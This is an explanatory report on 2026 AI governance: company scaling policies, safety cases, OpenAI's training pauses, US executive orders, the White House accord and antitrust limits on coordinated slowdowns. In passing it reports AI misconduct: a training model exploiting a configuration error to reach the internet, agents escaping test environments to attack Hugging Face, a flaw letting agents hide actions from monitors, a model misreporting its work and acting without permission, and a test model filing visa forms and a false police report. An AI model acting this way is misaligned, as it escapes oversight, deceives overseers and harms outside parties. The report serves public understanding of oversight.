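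Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this pledge with two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to carry out the first whatever its competitors do. The second consists of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

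Anthropic gave further reasons in its review of the policy. Ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade outsiders that a threshold mattered, and the political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

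Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research in sensitive fields, including AI itself. If it has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

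Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. A competitor's progress can therefore end the delay even if Anthropic's safeguards have not improved, whereas under the old pledge only better safeguards could end it.

Anthropic has revised the text several times since. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, a change it described as mostly a clarification. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also revises the threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 had set that threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic decided that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration,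 and Anthropic admits it has been hard to define. Speed itself triggers this kind of guardrail, so someone has to measure the pace of the field before applying it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no company's safety promises were worth anything. The change shows that a company can remove a voluntary gate before reaching it. But it is poor evidence against gates in general, since Anthropic mainly objected that the gate bound only one competitor. The policy itself recommends that outside bodies, possibly under national regulation, decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

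### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. A developer starts with a claim such as "this model will not sabotage our work", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

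Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, provides an example of the smaller claims. In November 2026 it agreed to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that hard tests do not provoke it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If the evidence for one claim is weak, a reader can see how much of the argument depends on that claim.

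Developers like safety cases because a fixed list of requirements quickly goes out of date. Amodei wrote that low-value requirements on a rigid list might take up 95 per cent of a company's compliance effort while the list omitted some of the biggest risks. A safety case is an argument, so developers can adapt it to a new model, but someone has to judge whether it is good enough.

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Under the guidelines, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating from training data, keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions, and set thresholds that block a run if the model too often recognises that it is in a test. A monitor should be able to pause a run automatically. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the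 research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would also have to approve training. Thezvi would add approval from the board and the technical staff, and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitting that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also left out internal and external deployment. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had gone further by introducing safety cases and requiring a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to public release.

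OpenAI's own account suggests that no developer could currently comply with a law requiring an aviation-quality safety case before every training run. Such a law would stop training until the science improved, and nobody could say when that would be. If the law instead accepted the best argument available, training could continue, but the result would depend heavily on who judged the argument.

OpenAI largely judges its own work. The outside assessors who started in November, Apollo among them, have less access than its employees, although Altman had promised the same access, as thezvi pointed out. Outsiders can find problems that a company misses. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production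 safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI halted its own work several times during 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways existing tests had not caught. OpenAI restored limited access once it had built new tests and could monitor the model's whole sequence of actions.

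After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and decided one by one which could resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI then needed adequate safeguards to continue developing Astra as well as to release it.

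On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Many Astra workloads also had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until the runs met the requirements, however long that took, as Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported.

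On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the rebuilt environments, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It also built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

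During this pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not among the models it had stopped training. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and build later models from it, so the decision held back a product more than research.

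OpenAI made each of these decisions itself, and Anthropic also chose to delay its next training run by at least six weeks from November. But in late September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies.

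The stops clearly delayed OpenAI's work. In August it wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figure, and in November it said that its safety requirements slowed releases. As a rough estimate, if the two-week and 11-day pauses had each stopped all progress at the company, with capability doubling every four months, OpenAI would have ended up about 13 per cent behind where it would otherwise have been. The true loss could be smaller, because other research continued, or larger, because some work stayed on hold for longer.

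A loss of that size at one company would be hard to see in measurements of the whole field. Anthropic had just released a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI still described frontier capabilities as "rapidly accelerating", as it had in August. The evidence establishes that OpenAI faced delays, but not that the frontier advanced more slowly.

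### Is a strict gate pacing under another name?

There is a good argument that a guardrail is also a speed limit if developers must meet a standard before they can proceed. Whoever writes the standard can choose one that nobody can meet, which amounts to a ban. Even an attainable standard can take so long to meet that it sets an industry's pace. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the US and European regulatory pipelines. Uthmeier's request has the form of a guardrail, since OpenAI could resume work after outsiders approved its precautions, but it would immediately stop development at that one company. OpenAI put the word "pacing" in the title of its August announcement and wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

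The counterargument is that a developer can get through a gate faster by doing better safety work. Suppose two companies with the 120-day cycle from the earlier example must each pass a safety gate before their next run. One has its safeguards ready and passes at once, while the other always needs another 90 days. The first completes 3.0 cycles a year and the second 1.7. A general limit on the growth of capabilities would hold both to the same speed. OpenAI's September pause fits this pattern, because the company ended it by finding and repairing flaws.

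This argument is sound only if developers know what would lift the restriction. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will keep its training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", without explaining what would justify it. A company can work under a vague rule it wrote for itself, but if a regulator imposed the same rule, developers could not plan around it and would have little reason to expect that more safety work would shorten the wait.

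How much a guardrail slows development also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under a safety case, the developer must show that its model is safe enough, so it cannot proceed if the evidence is inconclusive. Under the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must find that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so inconclusive evidence lets development continue. If most results are as ambiguous as Anthropic's biology trials, a safety case requirement would often stop development and the emergency power rarely would, even if both relied on the same tests of the same model.

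## How did the US government adopt guardrails while refusing to slow development?

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power depends on a vote in Congress. President Trump's administration made AI policy through executive orders, a one-page agreement with six companies and a task force. Nearly all the guardrails in these measures are voluntary. The clearest exception came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models and both went offline for 18 days.

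### Early policy, from 2025 to March 2026

Trump began his second term by revoking Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight. His own order of 23 January 2025, reproduced in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, described a race for global dominance that the US had to win, as it had won the space race. The plan called for fewer regulations, but one section dealt with keeping the government at the forefront of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, so the administration accepted one kind of guardrail early on. But the White House addressed the plan mainly to federal agencies and did not require developers to hand over their models.

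The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents Trump's December 2025 executive order as protection against inconsistent and costly state laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration had to work through the courts and Congress. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit challenging Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted.

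In a legislative framework in March 2026, the White House (2026) asked Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI, and to override state laws that impose undue burdens. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their control over where data centres go, and the rules for their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development or to punish a developer for crimes that other people commit with its model. If Congress adopted the framework as written, it would probably override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, because those laws regulate developers directly.

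The framework also asked Congress to make sure national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and to plan for the concerns they raise, in consultation with developers. The administration's next order moved toward this goal.

### The 90-day draft and the 30-day order

By May the White House had drafted an executive order that would let the government study a new model for 90 days before its public release. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* cites several sources who described the scheme as voluntary. On 21 May, hours before the planned announcement, Trump postponed the signing. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and worried it could hurt American companies in their competition with China.

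The White House was divided over the draft. The lobbying firm BGR writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Trump reportedly rejected the draft after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. An anonymous blog, fn-post (2026), adds that Sacks warned a voluntary review could "harden", but the post is weak evidence of what he told the president. A former federal official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that the administration had rejected guardrails so loudly that it had no better word for the testing it now wanted.

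Trump signed a smaller version in private on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to design a process that starts with classified tests of how well a model can hack. If a model passes a threshold, the director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic espionage and defends military networks, designates it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, and early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure.

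JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* and The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order counts the days back from the release to trusted partners and sets no interval before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered its model for two days would comply, as would one that never offered it.

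The order's threshold concerns only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not count as a covered model unless it was also good at breaking into computers. The order also sets out no response if a model is found to be dangerous. Its section on frontier models expressly gives agencies no authority to require a licence, preclearance or permit, so an official who found a dangerous model could warn the developer but could not use this order to delay the release.

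BGR called the voluntary framework a workable starting point. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it builds significant institutions, including the classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. Once those exist, a later president or Congress could make the review mandatory without having to develop the tests.

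### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, the administration imposed a licence requirement on two of them. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched days earlier. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because sorting users by nationality is hard, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

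Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June in a letter stating that the models could be exported without a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a post reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

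The controls did not violate the June order, because its licensing clause limits only what agencies may do under that section and does not affect export powers. But they were hard to reconcile with the policy behind the order, since the government had refused to create an approval process and had now made access to two models depend on its permission. The controls did not amount to a limit on the pace of development, because Anthropic could keep training new models, although losing its foreign employees' access to the current ones may have slowed its research.

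### What officials refused in September

Reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked Trump about Amodei's proposal on 13 September, the day after it was published. He answered, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," but added that negative forces were bringing up things that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*). A day later he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

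The two statements conflict on guardrails but agree on speed. CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports the second, in which Trump also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He may have meant the June export controls. If so, he objected less to the government stopping a company than to a rule for when it should do so.

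Other officials also rejected mandatory limits. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, rejected a pause on 30 September because other countries would continue, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. He compared the government's approach with early aviation, when the US promoted flying and safety together. Amodei also used aviation as his model, but he wanted AI to have a regulator like the one that can ground unsafe aircraft.

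A government approval process was a separate request, because it would hold back individual models without limiting the whole field. The government had already declined to create one in its June order. Sacks objected to the idea again in a post of 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He told the companies to stop pretending they needed an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Courts can hold a company responsible after a dangerous product causes harm, but a company with official approval might use that approval as a defence.

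The companies also wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. He argued that such rules would protect established companies from challengers, though he described this as his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Some lawmakers also questioned the exemption, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

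### Why competitors cannot simply agree to wait

Suppose two developers plan to release stronger models in March and April. Each is free to decide on its own to wait until September. But if they agree to wait, customers lose about six months in which the two would have competed on quality and price, and neither company risks losing business to the other. The agreement has much the same effect as an agreement between two factories to produce less.

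The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that regulators or plaintiffs could describe a pacing agreement as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The companies could reply that they were preventing a catastrophe, but pacing agreements are useful because they remove the competitive pressure that the Act protects.

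Companies have several lawful ways to cooperate, but most of them stop short of an agreement on speed:

- **Sharing technical warnings.** In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies could usually share information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. Developers could use this as a model for warning each other about a jailbreak or a way that agents escape from tests. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement does not settle whether they may coordinate their pace, capabilities or release dates.
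- **Joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some legal protection to joint research and production, which could include work on safety. Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial for pacing.
- **Asking first.** Companies can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was also reportedly considering new guidance.
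- **A new statute.** Congress could exempt a defined kind of agreement. A law that made every developer slow down would also avoid the problem, because the companies would then be obeying the law and would not need to agree among themselves.

An exemption in a statute gives more protection than a favorable response from an agency, because a Justice Department promise not to sue doesn't stop customers or rivals from suing. Private plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the alleged coordination to pace AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

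Lawyers and companies disagree about how much antitrust law restricts cooperation on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division before Woodward, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not forbid it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. They are probably right about exchanging test methods or warnings, but their reasoning does not cover an agreement to hold back the next model. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond permission to talk.

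Sacks thought the companies could avoid the problem by slowing down on their own, and his answer to Amodei and Altman was "go ahead". He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI don't need anyone's permission because they have a duopoly at the frontier and, by their own account, a widening lead. He added that they have commercial reasons to slow down, since they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers prefer reliable models.

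Sacks is right that a company may slow down alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026. But neither can be sure the other will wait, and Sacks suggested that the easiest way for them to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". An antitrust plaintiff would attack exactly that kind of agreement between the two leading companies, yet in the same post he told them to stop pretending that the law had to give way.

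### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after refusing a slowdown, Trump signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the same day he ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is why many bodies have the term in their names even though it doesn't refer to superhuman machines.

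The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
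2. **An internal team.** The company gives a team the job of checking that the controls and monitoring work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body assesses the same controls and monitoring.
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors and make sure that the company acts on them.

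The first layer goes further than the June order, which dealt only with hacking skills. It covers biological and chemical dangers, and its clause on unintended access describes what happened at Hugging Face. The administration thus endorsed precautions against loss of control two weeks after the president dismissed the warnings about it as a hoax.

None of the layers requires a company to pass a safety check before it can continue training or selling a model. A company has to fix the problems its auditor finds, but it may keep training or selling the model while it does so. The accord sets no danger threshold and no limit on internal use. It also carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out. The Illinois law does impose fines and require publication.

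Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Some signatories were already taking the measures in some form or had previously promised to. Biden had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in July and September 2023. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned whether the companies' intentions match the public interest and noted that better models would make hacking incidents more serious. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

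Amodei signed the accord although it gave him neither a limit on the pace of development nor a waiver. He told reporters that the technology had very real risks and that how to address them was "still under discussion". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Crowell & Moring thinks those meetings may raise antitrust concerns too.

### The Super Intelligence Force

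On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Clayton chairs it. Its vice chairs are Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Trump told the force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans, according to the announcement in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

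The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report to the president. The charter calls for addressing AI threats while preventing overregulation. The report must cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards.

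*Trump’s AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders divided the work. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, while Michael builds a system for companies to give early warning of incidents. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. Sacks, a prominent opponent of pacing, chairs the advisers' council, so he may oversee an important part of the evidence. According to a White House account, the task force's first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

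The vice chairs have nevertheless described a more active government than "self-policing" suggests. On 12 October, Kupor said that officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards, with the government still able to check their findings and enforce the law. He opposed a broad slowdown in the same interview because rival countries would continue.

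### Incident reports, from a demand to an incentive

The task force's first case came from Anthropic, which told the authorities that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department did not process any of the applications, and the model did not compromise the department's systems. Another incident involved a false murder report to the Philadelphia police, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

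In mid-October the task force responded with a statement telling the whole industry that companies had to report incidents immediately, repair the damage and cooperate with law enforcement. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, and warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification. The demand was broader than the state laws described earlier, which mostly require reports only when someone suffers harm. A few unprocessed visa forms would probably not have triggered a report under the Illinois definition.

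The task force named no statute that creates such a duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* relayed an account of the statement and found no sanctions or mechanism for checking compliance in it. The charter also suggests that the duty had no clear legal basis, since it has the task force examine whether the law should require notification, which would hardly be necessary if the law already did. On 17 October Clayton cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). He wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", but also said it should not be "holding people back".

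According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force changed its approach in November and advised federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, at least for the next 12 months. The details are uncertain because Emergent is a software vendor and its article places the meeting both on a Thursday and on 14 November, which was a Saturday.

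The advice makes sense as a way to obtain information. A company that reports an incident gives officials evidence against itself, and if it expects punishment, it may investigate slowly or decide that the problem doesn't count as an incident. Limited liability makes reporting less risky, but the task force had named no penalty for failing to report. The advice also could not protect a company from state attorneys general or private lawsuits, so a company with a serious incident would still have good reason to consult its lawyers before disclosing it.

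### The December deadlines

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when task force members met the six companies. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They also committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

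The wording about the board is weaker. Each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of directors meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord. The statement sets no date for completing a first audit. Even so, the companies would have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. Before its report is due in February, the task force would also know whether the companies had met both deadlines.

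### Enforcement through existing law

Officials often respond to calls for new rules by pointing to existing ones. Ferguson opened an FTC investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the agency will compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. FTC enforcement could give the accord some force that its text lacks. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor had checked its models, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

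The Justice Department set up its own AI task force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Its six functions include organising criminal and civil enforcement, preventing conflicts between investigations, recommending priorities and writing guidance for prosecutors. It also advises on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it before opening an AI investigation or bringing charges. According to the National Law Review (2026), they do not appear to need its approval, but the extra step will probably slow investigations.

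Existing laws may fit AI agents badly. Legal experts warn in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* that legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Anti-hacking law usually depends on what a person intended, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The June order has the same gap, because it asks prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That description fits a criminal using a model better than a developer whose model acts without instructions.

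### Which parts are binding

| Measure | Who must comply | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| June order on model review | Federal agencies; developers may take part | Nothing, for a developer |
| Export controls of 12 to 30 June | Anthropic | Penalties under export law |
| September accord and December deadlines | The six signatories, by their own promise | No penalty; possible FTC action over false public claims |
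| October demand for incident reports | All AI companies, according to the task force | No penalty named |
| FTC investigation | The companies under investigation | The FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands |
| Consumer protection, liability and criminal law | Everyone | Damages, fines or prosecution |

By early December the administration had kept to its main refusals. It had imposed no general limit on capabilities, created no standing approval process and granted no antitrust exemption. It had moved a long way on guardrails, from an Action Plan that relied on federal agencies for testing to promises of outside audits by set dates, though its language had become stricter much more than the law had.

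Refusing a voluntary measure also carries some risk. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could stop the sale of a model within a day, and the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk. A company that ignored the task force's demand for incident reports could not be sure that the government would leave it alone. That uncertainty may lead developers to comply, but they have less protection than they would under a statute. The FRONTIER Act would at least require written reasons for a final order, whereas Anthropic said it had received no detailed reasons for the export controls.

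Democrats object that these measures could easily be undone. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, told CNN that the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public relations exercise, the Hindustan Times reported. Trahan's point about durability is hard to dispute, since Trump cancelled Biden's AI order when he took office and his successor could dissolve the task force in the same way. The administration can answer that it obtained promises of audits from six companies in one afternoon, while Congress was still considering a bill, though those promises will last only as long as the companies find it worthwhile to keep them.

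## Why do officials call catastrophic warnings speculative, and do their reasons hold?

While the administration was asking companies for audits and incident reports, its leaders told the public that the worst dangers were imaginary. On 14 September 2026, Trump spoke by phone with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. "It's a hoax," Trump said of the warnings, as Garekar reported. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." According to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026), he also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" that day. Other officials gave different reasons, most of which could be sound even if the warnings were true.

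### Denial, doubt and rejection of the remedy

Trump denied that the danger exists. Vice President JD Vance made a weaker claim in an interview on the same day. According to Arvinte (2026), in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”*, he said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life and worried much more about a steady erosion of privacy. Someone who thinks a risk is unproven can still be persuaded by new evidence that someone who calls it a hoax would dismiss.

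Officials can also accept the risk but reject regulation. At an AI summit in Los Angeles that week, Vance told companies that if they were creating Frankenstein's monster, they should stop, and should not ask the government for regulation. He added that they should give others the tools to defend themselves. Because he said "if", he did not have to say whether he believed they were creating one. Antena 3's *„Dacă tot creați monstrul lui Frankenstein, opriți-vă”*, which relays a report by the Guardian, treats his remarks as a break with Trump. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called them a half-sceptical act that other Republicans could copy.

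Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, came closer to accepting that there was a problem. On 13 September he said that AI might become able to overcome existing cyber defences. But he called AI safety a "solvable problem" and suggested that Amodei's outside evaluators could be a model for the private sector (Ingham, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*).

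Officials disagreed in private too. The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wanted stronger protections. Bessent had helped to plan an independent regulator modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers. Vance himself had suggested using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make AI companies disclose information. These accounts suggest that the president's word "hoax" was never the settled view of his government.

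### No catastrophe has happened

Vance's statement that he saw no evidence is the most defensible official argument. No AI system has caused mass death, and the forecasts conflict. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a similar warning, admitted that it is very hard to convey concrete scenarios. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, compared the risk to aliens landing tomorrow. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk after the attack on Hugging Face, he called it "a made-up risk" that came mainly from science fiction, and said that biological warfare and nuclear war were real risks.

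Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, the way an insurer can with house fires, so Vance is right that nobody has proved the danger.

From the start, the administration had placed the burden of proof on the people giving the warnings. In Paris on 11 February 2025, Vance told an international summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He argued that building power plants and chip factories would win it. He also said that this did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window" (quoted in Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for rejecting the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should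 act against a serious danger before they have proof of it.

But the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. Amodei's forecast was about models more capable than those of September 2026, so he and his critics both expected no such disaster by then, and its absence doesn't help us decide who is right. The attack on Hugging Face is more informative. Anyone confident that developers could keep their agents inside a test environment should have been surprised when hundreds of agents got out and attacked another company. The attack gives us more reason to expect that developers will lose control of stronger systems, though it doesn't show that those systems could kill anyone. Kaplan's contrast with biological warfare is also less clear than it looks, because one of the dangers evaluators test for is that a model will help someone make a biological weapon.

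The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI develops faster than researchers can study its risks. Governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for firm evidence, the technology may cause harm first. Waiting is tolerable for most products because a legislature can respond to the first accidents, though that approach fails if the first accident does irreversible harm.

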